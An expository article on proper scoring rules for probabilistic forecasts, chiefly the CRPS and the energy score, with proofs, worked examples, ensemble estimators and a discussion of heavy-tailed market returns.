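# Scoring probabilistic forecasts with the CRPS and the energy score, and testing them on rare large moves

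## What a probabilistic forecast is and what a fair score must do

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for each value that an unknown quantity might take, while an ordinary forecast gives a single value. Weather services make probabilistic forecasts for rainfall and temperature, the Bank of England for inflation, and risk managers for the value of a portfolio (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*).

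Comparing two probabilistic forecasters is difficult because each forecast is a set of probabilities, while the outcome is a single number. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast against the outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades forecasts of one quantity, and the energy score extends it to several quantities together. Both give forecasters a reason to state the probabilities they believe. However, their averages change little with the probability a forecast gives to rare large events, which matter most to anyone worried about floods or market crashes.

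### The forecast as a distribution

A forecaster wants to predict the percentage change in a share index between today's close and tomorrow's. "No change" is a reasonable best guess, but a single best guess does not quantify uncertainty, as the statistician Johanna Ziegel notes in the lecture slides *Proper scoring rules*. A predictive distribution, written F, quantifies it by giving all the probabilities that the forecaster assigns to the possible changes. As a worked example, let F be a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1%.

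We can write the same F in several ways. The cumulative distribution function gives, for each value x, the probability F(x) that the change will be x or lower. Here F(0) is 50%, F(−1) is about 16% and F(−2) is about 2.3%. A quantile gives the value that corresponds to a chosen probability. The 5% quantile is the change that the outcome has a 5% chance of falling below, which for this F is −1.64%. The density f(x) is the slope of the cumulative function at x, so it is high where outcomes are likely. In this example it is about seven times as high at zero as at −2%.

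Many models have no formula for F and simulate possible outcomes instead. A weather service runs its model from several slightly different starting states, and a trading desk might simulate a thousand versions of tomorrow. The resulting finite set of outcomes is called an ensemble, and the share of its members at or below x is used as F(x). An ensemble of 1,000 changes drawn from the bell curve above would contain about 23 falls of more than 2%.

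### Why a point error cannot grade it

The most obvious grade for a forecast is the absolute error, the distance between the predicted value and the outcome. It uses only the centre of the forecast distribution, so it ignores the spread. Suppose a second forecaster, like the one above, gives a bell curve centred on zero, but with a standard deviation of 3%. If the index falls by 2.5%, both get an absolute error of 2.5, even though the first gave a fall of that size or worse a probability of 0.6% and the second gave it 20%.

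Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that averaging the squared error over the whole distribution does not fix this either. That score is the average squared distance between the outcome and a value drawn from F. If the outcome follows a distribution G, the expected score is the variance of F, plus the variance of G, plus the squared gap between their means. The forecaster can't control the variance of G, but can cut the variance of F to zero by forecasting a single point. This score is therefore worse than one that ignores uncertainty, because it rewards forecasters for hiding theirs.

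### Propriety

What went wrong is that the forecaster's best strategy was not to report what he or she believed. In a set of lecture slides, Gneiting presents the requirement as a story about a company that hires a forecaster. The forecaster's best assessment is G, the forecast actually handed over is F, and after the outcome y the forecaster pays a penalty S(F, y). The company wants F to equal G. It can count on that only if honesty minimises the expected penalty:

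E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] for every F and every G, where the outcome Y follows G.

A scoring rule that satisfies this inequality is proper. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G. The right side minus the left is the excess score, which measures how much worse F does in expectation than the true distribution. Lower scores are better here. Gneiting and Raftery use the opposite sign, but most newer work treats scores as penalties, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

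If G is the forecaster's belief, the inequality means that reporting anything other than G can't improve the score the forecaster expects. G can also be the distribution that actually generates the outcomes, in which case no other forecast can beat it on average in the long run. A worse forecast can still win on a single day. Under most sensible scores, the nervous forecaster will beat the calm one on the day of the 2.5% fall, even if the calm one had the probabilities right.

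The absolute error of the median is a proper score, but not a strictly proper one. No forecast scores better on average than the distribution the forecaster believes, but every distribution with the same median scores equally well. In general, proper scores that are not strictly proper ignore some aspect of the prediction (*Prediction scores*, documentation for the statistics package inlabru).

### A proof for yes/no events

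Propriety is easiest to prove for an event that either happens or does not. The event here is a fall of more than 1.28% tomorrow, which has a 10% probability under the calm forecast. The forecaster quotes a probability p, and the outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is (p − o)².

If the event's true probability is q, the score is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. Its expected value is therefore

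q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the quoted probability p. The excess score, (p − q)², is the squared error in that probability. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

Replace the square with an absolute value and the proof collapses. The expected value of |p − o| is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, or q + p(1 − 2q). For the 10% event this is 0.1 + 0.8p, which keeps falling as p falls, all the way to zero:

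| Quoted probability | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute probability error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1000 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.0925 | 0.14 |
| 10% (honest) | 0.0900 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.1000 | 0.26 |

Under this linear score, a forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance gets the best expected score by quoting 0%. The same is true for any event with a probability below one half, so the score favors a 0% forecast for every rare event. Wilson (2008), in *Another look at proper scoring rules for probability forecasts*, grants that linear scores are appealingly simple, but they are not proper.

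Tuning a forecast on an improper score can make it much worse. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure in the North American Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000, each from a five-member ensemble. The ensembles were too narrow, since the typical error of their mean was 3.30 millibars and their typical spread was only 2.13. Gneiting and Raftery turned each ensemble into a normal distribution, multiplied its standard deviation by a factor r, and looked for the r with the best average score. Under four proper scores, including the CRPS, the best r was between 1.62 and 2.41, so widening the forecasts improved all four scores. They also tried two improper scores, the density at the observed value and the probability within one millibar of it. The best r was 0.05 for the first and 0.02 for the second, so tuning on them would have cut the standard deviation, which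 was already too small, to a twentieth or a fiftieth of its size.

### Other measures and terms

Gneiting and colleagues distinguish two qualities of a forecast, calibration and sharpness. A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that over many days, events given a 10% probability happen about one time in ten. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, and it depends only on the forecasts. A forecaster who issues the same long-run distribution every day can be well calibrated, but one who correctly uses each day's conditions can be sharper while staying calibrated. Proper scores reward both qualities.

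The logarithmic score is −log f(y), the negative logarithm of the density at the value that occurred. Taking the logarithm makes the improper density score from the pressure study strictly proper. For a yes/no event, the score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then occurs receives an infinite penalty.

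The pinball loss, or quantile loss, scores a forecast of a single quantile. If the forecast for the quantile at level α is r and the outcome is y, the penalty is α(y − r) when y is above r and (1 − α)(r − y) when it is below. At the 5% level, the penalty is 0.95 for each percentage point the outcome falls below the forecast and 0.05 for each point above it. Because of this imbalance, forecasting the true 5% quantile gives the lowest expected penalty. At the 50% level, the pinball loss is half the absolute error.

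A skill score compares a forecast with a reference, often the long-run distribution of past values. For scores where zero is perfect, it is 1 minus the forecast's average score divided by the reference's average score. A skill score of 1 is therefore perfect, 0 means the forecast does as well as the reference, and a negative value means it does worse. Dividing by the reference's score generally makes a proper score improper. However, Gneiting and Raftery report from earlier work that, for the Brier skill score, the gain from reporting a forecast other than the one you believe becomes negligible over a large sample.

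### Tails, and how heavy they are

The tail of a distribution is the part beyond a high or low threshold, where rare large values lie. A normal distribution has thin tails. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated that if daily losses were normally distributed, a loss of at least three standard deviations should come about once in 741 trading days, and one of at least six about once in a billion. Doubling the threshold from three to six standard deviations therefore makes the loss more than a million times rarer. The paper was a response to Goldman Sachs's finance chief, who had attributed a fund's losses in August 2007 to "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

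In a heavy-tailed distribution the probability falls far more slowly, roughly as a power of the distance from the centre, and that power is called the tail index. With a tail index of 3, doubling the threshold makes the event only about eight times rarer. Rama Cont's 2001 list of regularities in market returns puts the tail index between two and five for most data sets (reproduced in Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues, 2023, *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets*). Newer estimates fall in the same range. In *Retained hidden excess generates memory in price-limited markets*, Das (2026) fitted Student's t distribution to the daily returns of 13 stock indices since 1990. Student's t is a family of bell-shaped distributions whose tail index is set by a number called the degrees of freedom. The fitted values ran from 2.41 to 3.99, with a mean of 3.15. For the S&P 500,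 the main stock index of large US companies, Das found 2.83, and *Lévy-Flow Models* (2026) gives about 2.5 using a different method.

The table compares a normal distribution with a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which Das uses as a benchmark. Both have the same standard deviation. For each, the table shows the probability of a move of at least a given size, up or down.

| Size of move | Normal | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom |
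|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 1 day in 3.2 | 1 day in 5.5 |
| 2 standard deviations | 1 day in 22 | 1 day in 25 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1 day in 370 | 1 day in 72 |
| 4 standard deviations | 1 day in 15,800 | 1 day in 162 |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 day in 1.74 million | 1 day in 309 |

The normal and t distributions give almost the same probability of a daily move of two standard deviations or more. For moves of five or more, the probabilities differ by a factor of more than 5,000. The normal distribution implies one such day in about 7,000 years of trading, and the t distribution implies about 0.8 a year. The historical rate is much closer to the t distribution's: CFA Institute's *Fact File* (2012) found 0.68 such moves a year in the S&P 500 from January 1950 to July 2012.

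Six of those days fell in 1987 and 18 in 2008, together more than half of the total. The count uses one standard deviation for all six decades, so part of the heaviness of the tails comes from mixing calm years with turbulent ones. A forecaster who had widened F during the autumn of 2008 would have found those days less surprising. But Cont's list also includes the finding that returns still have heavy tails, though lighter ones, after a correction for changing volatility.

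Suppose a bank has two models of the index, one with normal tails and one with heavy tails, and their average CRPS is nearly equal after a few years. This doesn't show that the models are equally good at forecasting large moves. *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS*, by Ruparell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), calls the CRPS a great summary of average performance that gives no information about any particular threshold. On most days the bank could use either model, but the choice could matter on a day when the index moves by five standard deviations.

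## Computing the CRPS for one quantity

The Brier score evaluates the probability of one event, such as a fall of more than 1.28%. A predictive distribution gives a probability for every possible cut-off, and the CRPS evaluates them all together. Matheson and Winkler introduced it in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (1976). Brown found an apparently equivalent rule by a different route at about the same time, and *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) cites his 1974 work for the definition. For many years the CRPS was awkward to use because it is an integral and few people had formulas for it. Gneiting and Raftery collected the results that make it easy to compute, and much of the later literature cites the 2007 journal version of their report.

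### Adding up Brier scores

In a 1973 report, *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, Matheson and Winkler objected that existing scores for continuous quantities, such as the logarithmic score, depend on the density at exactly the value that occurred. A forecaster gets no credit for putting a lot of probability close to that value.

Their alternative starts with an experimenter who picks a threshold x and keeps it secret. The experimenter will apply a proper yes/no score to the event "the outcome is x or lower". A forecaster who doesn't know x should give an honest probability for every possible threshold. The payment still depends on the arbitrary choice of x, so Matheson and Winkler removed the choice by integrating over all thresholds. With the Brier score as the yes/no score, this gives

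CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

The term 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when the threshold x is at or above the outcome y, and 0 otherwise. Plotted against x, it jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. The CRPS is named after the ranked probability score, an older score for ordered categories that adds up Brier scores over a finite list of thresholds.

As a worked example, take an ensemble of three simulated changes in the share index, −1%, 0% and 2%, and suppose the index actually rises by 0.5%. F(x) is the share of members at or below x, so it climbs in steps of one third:

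| Thresholds x | F(x) | 1{x ≥ y} | Squared gap | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 1 | 0.111 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 | 0.5 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 1.5 | 0.167 |

The forecast and the step agree below −1 and above 2, so those thresholds add nothing. The CRPS is the sum of the contributions, 0.5. Probabilities have no unit and the widths are in percentage points, so the score is in percentage points.

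If the forecast is a single value r, F is also a step, and the two steps differ by 1 between r and y. The CRPS is then the absolute error |y − r|, so we can compare a probabilistic forecast directly with a point forecast.

### The same score from quantiles and from distances

Some forecasters issue quantiles instead of a cumulative function. For them, the CRPS is twice the pinball loss, integrated over all quantile levels α from 0 to 1:

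CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ pinball loss of the α-quantile dα.

In the three-member example, the quantile is −1 for levels up to one third, 0 for levels up to two thirds, and 2 above that. Each range happens to contribute 1/12 to the integral, for a total of 0.25, and doubling gives 0.5 again. The doubling is necessary because the pinball loss of a point forecast, integrated over all levels, is half the absolute error.

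Matheson and Winkler also built scores from quantiles, starting from the "newsboy problem" of how many papers to order when unsold copies and missed sales have different costs. If the quantile scores use the pinball loss, and every threshold and every quantile level gets equal weight, the threshold and quantile constructions differ only by the factor of 2, although Matheson and Winkler called the two families of scores "completely different". *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2024) credits the quantile representation to a 2007 paper by Laio and Tamea.

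The quantile form shows how much each quantile level contributes to a model's score. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) reports the mean pinball loss at each level, which shows whether one model beats another in the centre of the distribution or in the tails.

The CRPS can also be written in terms of distances:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The expression E|X − y| is the average distance from a simulated value to the outcome, and E|X − X′| is the average distance between two simulated values.

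To see why this agrees with the integral over thresholds, note that the distance between two numbers is the length of the range of thresholds that separate them. Write H(x) for the step 1{x ≥ y}. A threshold x separates a draw from the outcome with probability F(1 − H) + (1 − F)H, and it separates two draws with probability 2F(1 − F). Integrating over x gives the two average distances. The distance form is therefore the integral of

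F(1 − H) + (1 − F)H − F(1 − F) = F² − 2FH + H = (F − H)²,

where the last step works because H is always 0 or 1, so H² = H.

Although the CRPS subtracts the forecast's spread, a forecaster can't get a low score just by issuing an incredibly wide ensemble because, as ECMWF's guide points out, the score is proper. Suppose, for example, that the forecast is a normal distribution centred exactly on the outcome, with standard deviation σ. The average distance from the draws to the outcome is 0.798σ, and half the average distance between draws is 0.564σ. The score is the difference, 0.234σ, so widening the forecast makes the score worse even in this most favourable case.

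### Why the true distribution has the best expected score

Suppose that the outcomes follow a distribution G and the forecaster issues F. At a single threshold x, the forecaster quotes F(x) for an event whose true probability is G(x). We already know the expected Brier score for this event: (F(x) − G(x))² plus G(x)(1 − G(x)). Integrating over all thresholds gives

E[CRPS(F, Y)] = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx + ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx.

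The second integral does not depend on F. It is the expected score of the true distribution G, and it equals half the average distance between two independent outcomes. The first integral is the excess score of F. It is zero when F = G and positive for any other F, because cumulative functions that differ at one point also differ over some range next to it. Forecasting G therefore gives a better average score than any other forecast, which means the CRPS is strictly proper.

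The formula also shows why the CRPS rewards getting the whole distribution right. The CRPS still penalizes a forecast with the correct median if its spread is too wide, and one with the correct mean and spread if its shape is wrong. The penalty depends on the size of the gap in probability and the width of the range it covers. A gap of 10 percentage points over a range one unit wide adds 0.1² × 1 = 0.01.

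The proof requires the second integral to be finite, so G must have a finite mean. Student's t distribution with 1 degree of freedom has no mean because its tails are too heavy. If outcomes followed it, every forecast would have an infinite expected score, and forecasters would gain nothing by reporting honestly. The distance form is also undefined for a forecast of this kind, since it becomes infinity minus infinity. The mean is finite for any number of degrees of freedom above 1, and Das's estimates for stock indices are all well above that.

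### The formula for a normal forecast

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Gneiting and Raftery give a formula that needs no integration. Let z = (y − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations between the outcome and the mean. Then, with the sign set so that lower is better,

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ],

where Φ and φ are the cumulative function and the density of the standard normal distribution, and 1/√π is about 0.564.

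The table gives the CRPS for two forecasts, N(0,1) and N(0,4). The second number is the variance, so N(0,4) has a standard deviation of 2. In the last row, the outcomes follow N(0,1).

| Outcome y | CRPS of N(0,1) | CRPS of N(0,4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.234 | 0.467 |
| 1 | 0.602 | 0.663 |
| 2 | 1.453 | 1.205 |
| 4 | 3.436 | 2.906 |
| Average when the truth is N(0,1) | 0.564 | 0.656 |

The narrower forecast scores better when the outcome is within about 1.2 of zero, which happens on 77% of days if N(0,1) is true. The wider forecast scores better on the other 23%, sometimes by a lot. On average, the true forecast scores better by 0.092, which is exactly the integral of (F − G)².

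An N(0,1) forecast scores 0.234 even when the outcome equals its mean, because it also gave probability to values that did not occur. Only a point forecast that turns out to be exactly right scores zero. For outcomes far from the mean, the score is very nearly the distance from the mean minus 0.564σ, so each further unit of distance adds about one unit to the score. For N(0,1) at y = 4, this approximation gives 3.436, which is correct to three decimals.

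In the share index example, the calm forecaster had a standard deviation of 1% and the nervous one 3%. On the day of the 2.5% fall, the nervous forecaster scores better, with 1.49 against 1.94. But if the calm forecaster's distribution is the true one, the nervous forecaster's long-run average is 0.831, while a point forecast of "no change" would average 0.798. Under the CRPS, a spread three times too wide is therefore slightly worse than no spread at all. Too narrow a spread is penalized less. A standard deviation of 0.5% averages 0.610, and halving the correct spread worsens the average score about half as much as doubling it.

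Similar formulas exist for many other distributions. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with the R package scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2017) lists more than twenty families for which the free package computes the CRPS exactly, including Student's t, the gamma distribution and mixtures of normals.

### Scoring an ensemble

When a model produces only simulated values x₁, …, x_m, the usual method is to put averages over the members in place of the expectations in the distance form:

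CRPS ≈ (1/m) Σ |x_i − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σ Σ |x_i − x_j|.

In the three-member example, the distances to the outcome are 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and their average is 1.167. The distances between members are 1, 2 and 3. The double sum counts each twice, for a total of 12, and dividing by 2 × 3² gives 0.667. The score is 1.167 − 0.667 = 0.5, the same as before.

With 1,000 members, the double sum has a million terms. Jordan and colleagues avoid this by sorting the members from lowest to highest and using an equivalent formula with a single sum:

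CRPS = (2/m²) Σ (x₍ᵢ₎ − y)(m·1{y < x₍ᵢ₎} − i + ½),

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest member. Sorting takes most of the time, and for 1,000 members it needs on the order of 10,000 steps.

Either formula gives the exact CRPS if the forecast is "one of these three values, with equal probability". Usually, though, the members are a sample from an underlying distribution that we want to grade, and the formula is then biased. The double sum includes each member's distance from itself, which is always zero, so it underestimates the spread. The formula subtracts the spread, so the score comes out too high.

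To correct this, we can divide by the number of pairs of different members, m(m − 1), instead of m². In the example, the spread term becomes 12/(2 × 3 × 2) = 1, and the score falls from 0.5 to 0.167. This is the "fair" CRPS, which Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, traces to work by Ferro and colleagues in 2008. The correction makes the score right on average over many samples, but a single fair score isn't very informative for a tiny ensemble. With two members, it is zero whenever the outcome lands between them, however far apart they are.

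Roberts also notes that the uncorrected score rewards overconfidence. To see how much, suppose the outcome is drawn from N(0,1) and a forecaster draws m independent members from a normal distribution centred on zero. The table gives the average uncorrected score when the forecaster also draws from N(0,1), and the standard deviation that would give the best average score.

| Members | Average uncorrected score with the true spread | Standard deviation with the best score |
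|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.752 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.621 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.575 | 0.96 |
| Unlimited | 0.564 | 1.00 |

With three members, the forecaster scores best by reporting about half the true spread. With 50 members, the distortion is minor. The fair score averages 0.564 in every row, and its best standard deviation is always 1.

The correction matters most when comparing ensembles of different sizes, which is why *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) uses the fair score. But the correction works only if the members are independent draws. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which describes a global weather model, mostly reports the uncorrected score because the model's members are not independent draws. The paper adds that the uncorrected score better reflects the forecasts users receive, and that the two scores differ little at around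 50 members.

Roberts shows that when the members are not independent, the fair score can be better for an ensemble that is too wide. Weather services often adjust an ensemble after running it, for example by moving every member away from the ensemble's average to increase the spread. Each adjusted member then depends on all the others. Roberts derives the adjustment that gives the best fair score in a simple model, in which the weather is a predictable part plus random noise. If both parts have the same variance and a three-member ensemble is already perfectly reliable, the formula multiplies the members' distances from their average by about 2.4. The adjusted ensemble gets a better fair score even though it is far too wide. The uncorrected score leads to the opposite error, with adjusted members that vary too little overall. I would therefore use the fair score for raw simulations and check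 the spread separately for anything adjusted this way.

### Comparing models over many cases

One day's CRPS is weak evidence of how well a model forecasts, so forecasters average the score over many cases. Gneiting and Raftery stress that two averages are directly comparable only if they cover exactly the same cases. A model tested in a calm year can easily have a lower average CRPS than a better model tested in a turbulent year, because calm years are easier to forecast.

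A small difference between two models' average scores may be due to luck, even when both are scored on the same cases. The natural check is to test whether the mean of the daily score differences is distinguishable from zero. Bad days tend to come in runs, so the test should not treat the days as independent. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* uses a standard error that allows for dependence between the differences on consecutive days.

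The CRPS has the unit of the quantity, so series with large movements dominate an average over several series. If a model doubles the correct spread for an index with a standard deviation of 1%, its average score rises by 0.092. The same mistake for a cryptocurrency with a standard deviation of 5% raises it by 0.46, five times as much. A common solution is to divide each series' score by a measure of its scale. *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (2023) divides by the mean absolute error of a point forecast at the mean before combining regions or cities. *STIPP* (Landry, Gouttevin and colleagues, 2026) standardises temperature, wind, humidity and rainfall before computing the scores used to train a weather model. Fixing the divisor in advance and using the same one for every model is safest, because if the divisor depends on a model's own forecast, the forecaster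 can influence it and the score may no longer be proper.

The skill score is one minus the ratio of a forecast's average score to a baseline's. If outcomes follow N(0,1) and the baseline always issues N(0,4), the true forecast has a skill of 1 − 0.564/0.656 = 0.14. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2026) compares general-purpose pretrained models with specialised ones on hourly electricity prices from 2021 to 2025. In Germany, the best pretrained model, TabPFN-3, had an average CRPS of 9.15 euros per megawatt-hour, against 10.70 for the better of the two specialised models. With that specialised model as the baseline, TabPFN-3 has a skill of 0.145.

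### Scores that are half the right size

Forecasters who work with quantiles usually approximate the CRPS by averaging the pinball loss over a grid of levels, such as the 99 percentiles, and doubling the result. The grid leaves out the outermost part of each tail. Lipiecki and Weron point out that some studies of electricity prices skip the doubling and call the average pinball loss the CRPS, so their values are half the true ones. *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (2023), for instance, labels the average pinball score over 99 percentiles "CRPS" in a results table.

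The mistake halves every model's score, so it doesn't change the ranking or the skill scores within one study. It matters when someone compares values from different studies, or compares the CRPS with the absolute error of a point forecast. Without the doubling, TabPFN-3's score in Germany would be about 4.6, and a reader could think the model was twice as accurate as it is.

Arnold and colleagues leave the factor of 2 out of their quantile formula, which they present as equal to the integral over thresholds. For a point forecast of 0 and an outcome of 1, the printed quantile formula gives ½, while the threshold formula gives 1.

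Readers can often spot a missing factor of 2 by dividing the reported CRPS by the mean absolute error of the median forecast. For a correct normal forecast with a constant spread, the ratio is 0.564/0.798, or about 0.71. Across the eleven models and three countries in Lipiecki and Weron's tables, it is always between 0.72 and 0.77. A ratio near 0.35 strongly suggests that the factor was left out.

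### Separating calibration from information

An average CRPS does not show what is wrong with a forecast. As ECMWF's guide says, a high value could come from too much spread, too little spread, a systematic bias, or an occasional ensemble member that is wildly off. Arnold and colleagues split the average into parts that narrow this down:

average CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

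Uncertainty measures how hard the outcomes are to predict. It is the average CRPS of a forecast that is the same every day, namely the distribution of all the outcomes in the test period. Its value is the same for every model.

The other two parts require a recalibrated version of the model's forecasts. Arnold and colleagues replace the forecasts with the distributions that give the lowest possible average CRPS on the actual outcomes, subject only to keeping the model's ordering. If the model gave every rainfall threshold at least as high a chance of being exceeded on Tuesday as on Monday, the recalibrated forecasts must do so too. Miscalibration is how much recalibrating lowers the average CRPS. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant forecast, so it measures how well the model tells different days apart.

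Their example uses ECMWF's one-day-ahead ensemble forecasts of rainfall at Frankfurt Airport. The ensemble's average CRPS was 0.75 millimetres, and recalibration lowered it to 0.41, so miscalibration was 0.34. The constant forecast scored 1.21, so discrimination was 0.80. Nearly half of the ensemble's score came from errors that a statistical correction could in principle remove. For the forecaster who always issues N(0,4) when the truth is always N(0,1), uncertainty over a long period is 0.564, discrimination is zero because the forecast never changes, and miscalibration is the whole excess of 0.092.

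The estimate of miscalibration depends on the decomposition method. For the same Frankfurt forecasts, older methods give values from 0.08 to 0.75. The 0.75 comes from a method that recalibrates only among days with identical forecasts. Real forecasts are almost never identical, so this method replaces each forecast with that day's outcome and counts the whole score as miscalibration. The 0.08 comes from Hersbach's popular method for ensembles, which can give negative discrimination. The newer method avoids both faults, but it fits the recalibrated forecasts to the same outcomes it scores them on, so with few cases it probably overstates how much recalibration would help in practice.

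It can also fail because too few pairs of forecasts can be ordered. Two normal forecasts with different standard deviations have cumulative functions that cross somewhere, often far out in a tail, so neither is higher at every threshold. If most pairs cross, the ordering places almost no constraint on the recalibrated forecasts, and they again collapse onto the outcomes. Arnold and colleagues address this by cutting off the forecasts outside the range of the observed values, at points where the cut changes the average CRPS by less than a thousandth. In one set of normal forecasts, this raised the share of comparable pairs from zero to about 90% or more. They justify ignoring the far tails by citing published doubts about whether the average CRPS can distinguish forecasts by their tails.

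## Scoring several quantities together with the energy score

A bank that holds ten stocks needs to know how likely they are to fall together. Averaging the CRPS over the stocks doesn't show whether a model gets this right, because each CRPS uses only the distribution of one stock, known as its marginal distribution. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* that univariate scores don't account for the dependence between quantities.

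Suppose two models forecast the daily changes of two stocks. Both models give each stock a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. In the first model the stocks are independent, and in the second they always move by the same amount. The two models always get identical CRPS values, but the probability that both stocks fall by more than 2% on the same day is 1 in 1,930 under the first model and 1 in 44 under the second.

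The same problem affects forecasts of one quantity over time. If we shuffle the values of a thousand simulated price paths within each day, Monday's value from one path may be followed by Tuesday's value from another. The paths no longer make sense, but the average CRPS is exactly the same. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (Ziel and Berk, 2019) shows this with monthly airline passenger numbers from 1949 to 1960. Ziel and Berk forecast twelve months at a time with an ordinary time-series model, then changed how its random errors were linked from one month to the next. The average CRPS was 28.28 for the original model, 28.32 when successive errors moved perfectly together, and 28.29 when they moved in perfect opposition.

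### From differences to distances

The energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery introduced, takes the distance form of the CRPS and replaces the difference between two numbers with the distance between two points:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β.

y is the list of outcomes, and X and X′ are independent draws of the whole list from the forecast. The symbol ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The exponent β can be any number strictly between 0 and 2. Nearly everyone uses β = 1, and with a single quantity the energy score is then the CRPS.

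At β = 2 the formula reduces to the squared distance between the outcome and the forecast's mean, so no other feature of the forecast would affect the score. As with the CRPS, the averages in the formula must be finite. For data with tails too heavy for β = 1, Ziel and Berk repeat the advice of Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Energy statistics*, to choose a small β.

For an ensemble of m members, averages again take the place of the expectations:

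ES ≈ (1/m) Σ ‖x_i − y‖ − (1/(2m²)) Σ Σ ‖x_i − x_j‖.

Suppose three members forecast the changes in two stocks as (3, 4), (−3, −4) and (3, −4), in percent, and neither stock moves. Each member is 5 away from the outcome. The distances between members are 10, 8 and 6, so the double sum, which counts each pair twice, is 48, and dividing by 2 × 3² gives 2.667. The energy score is 5 − 2.667 = 2.333.

If we pair the same values differently, as (3, −4), (−3, 4) and (3, −4), the CRPS is still 1.667 for the first stock and 2.222 for the second. But the distances between members are now 10, 10 and 0, and the energy score rises to 2.778. The energy score depends on the pairing because it uses distances between whole members.

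The fair correction works as it does for the CRPS, with m(m − 1) in place of m². The sorting shortcut doesn't work here, because points in several dimensions have no natural order. An ensemble of 1,000 members therefore requires computing all 499,500 pairwise distances. Ziel and Berk suggest comparing each member only with the next few in the list, which is much faster but gives a noisier estimate. The members must be in random order, since neighbours in a sorted list are too close together.

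### Putting the quantities on a common scale

Straight-line distance adds up squared differences, so the quantity with the largest differences dominates. The share index and the cryptocurrency from before have standard deviations of 1% and 5%. If a simulated day misses both by two standard deviations, the misses are 2 and 10 percentage points, and the distance is 10.2. If it had matched the index exactly, the distance would have been 10, so the index barely affects the score.

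The problem is worse when the quantities have different units. Converting air pressure from hectopascals to pascals multiplies every pressure difference by 100, which could change which of two weather models scores better. The usual remedy is to divide each quantity by a typical size, such as its standard deviation over a past period. R Documentation's *Energy distance score* describes a function with an option to standardise the data in this way. As with the CRPS, the divisors should be fixed in advance and identical for every model.

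### Why the energy score is strictly proper

If the outcomes follow G and the forecaster issues F, the excess score is

E‖X − Y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖^β,

where X and X′ come from F, and Y and Y′ from G. Ziel and Berk call this quantity the energy distance between F and G (some authors define it as twice as large). To prove strict propriety, we need to show that it is positive whenever F and G differ.

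For β = 1, we can prove this from what we know about the CRPS. If we project two points in a plane onto a line, the distance between their projections, averaged over all directions of the line, is 2/π times the true distance. The energy score for two quantities is therefore π/2 times the average CRPS of their projections over all directions. Each projection is a weighted combination of the quantities, such as a portfolio that holds both stocks or one that buys the first and shorts the second.

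The excess score is then π/2 times the average, over all directions, of the integral of the squared gap between the two cumulative functions. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every such combination has the same distribution under F and G, which by a theorem of Cramér and Wold means that F and G are the same. The argument works for any number of quantities, with a different constant in place of π/2. For other values of β, Ziel and Berk give a similar formula that integrates the squared gap between the distributions' characteristic functions, a kind of frequency description of each distribution.

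### A large error in dependence, a small change in the score

If the two stocks are in fact independent, the expected energy score of the true distribution is half the average distance between two independent outcomes, or 0.886. The forecast with perfect correlation has the correct marginal distributions, but its draws are on average 1.743 from the outcome, and half the average distance between two draws is 0.798, so its expected score is 1.743 − 0.798 = 0.945.

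The score rises by 0.059, or about 7%, although no positive correlation could be further from the truth than the one in the forecast. A forecast that correctly treated the stocks as independent but made both standard deviations about 60% too large would score equally badly.

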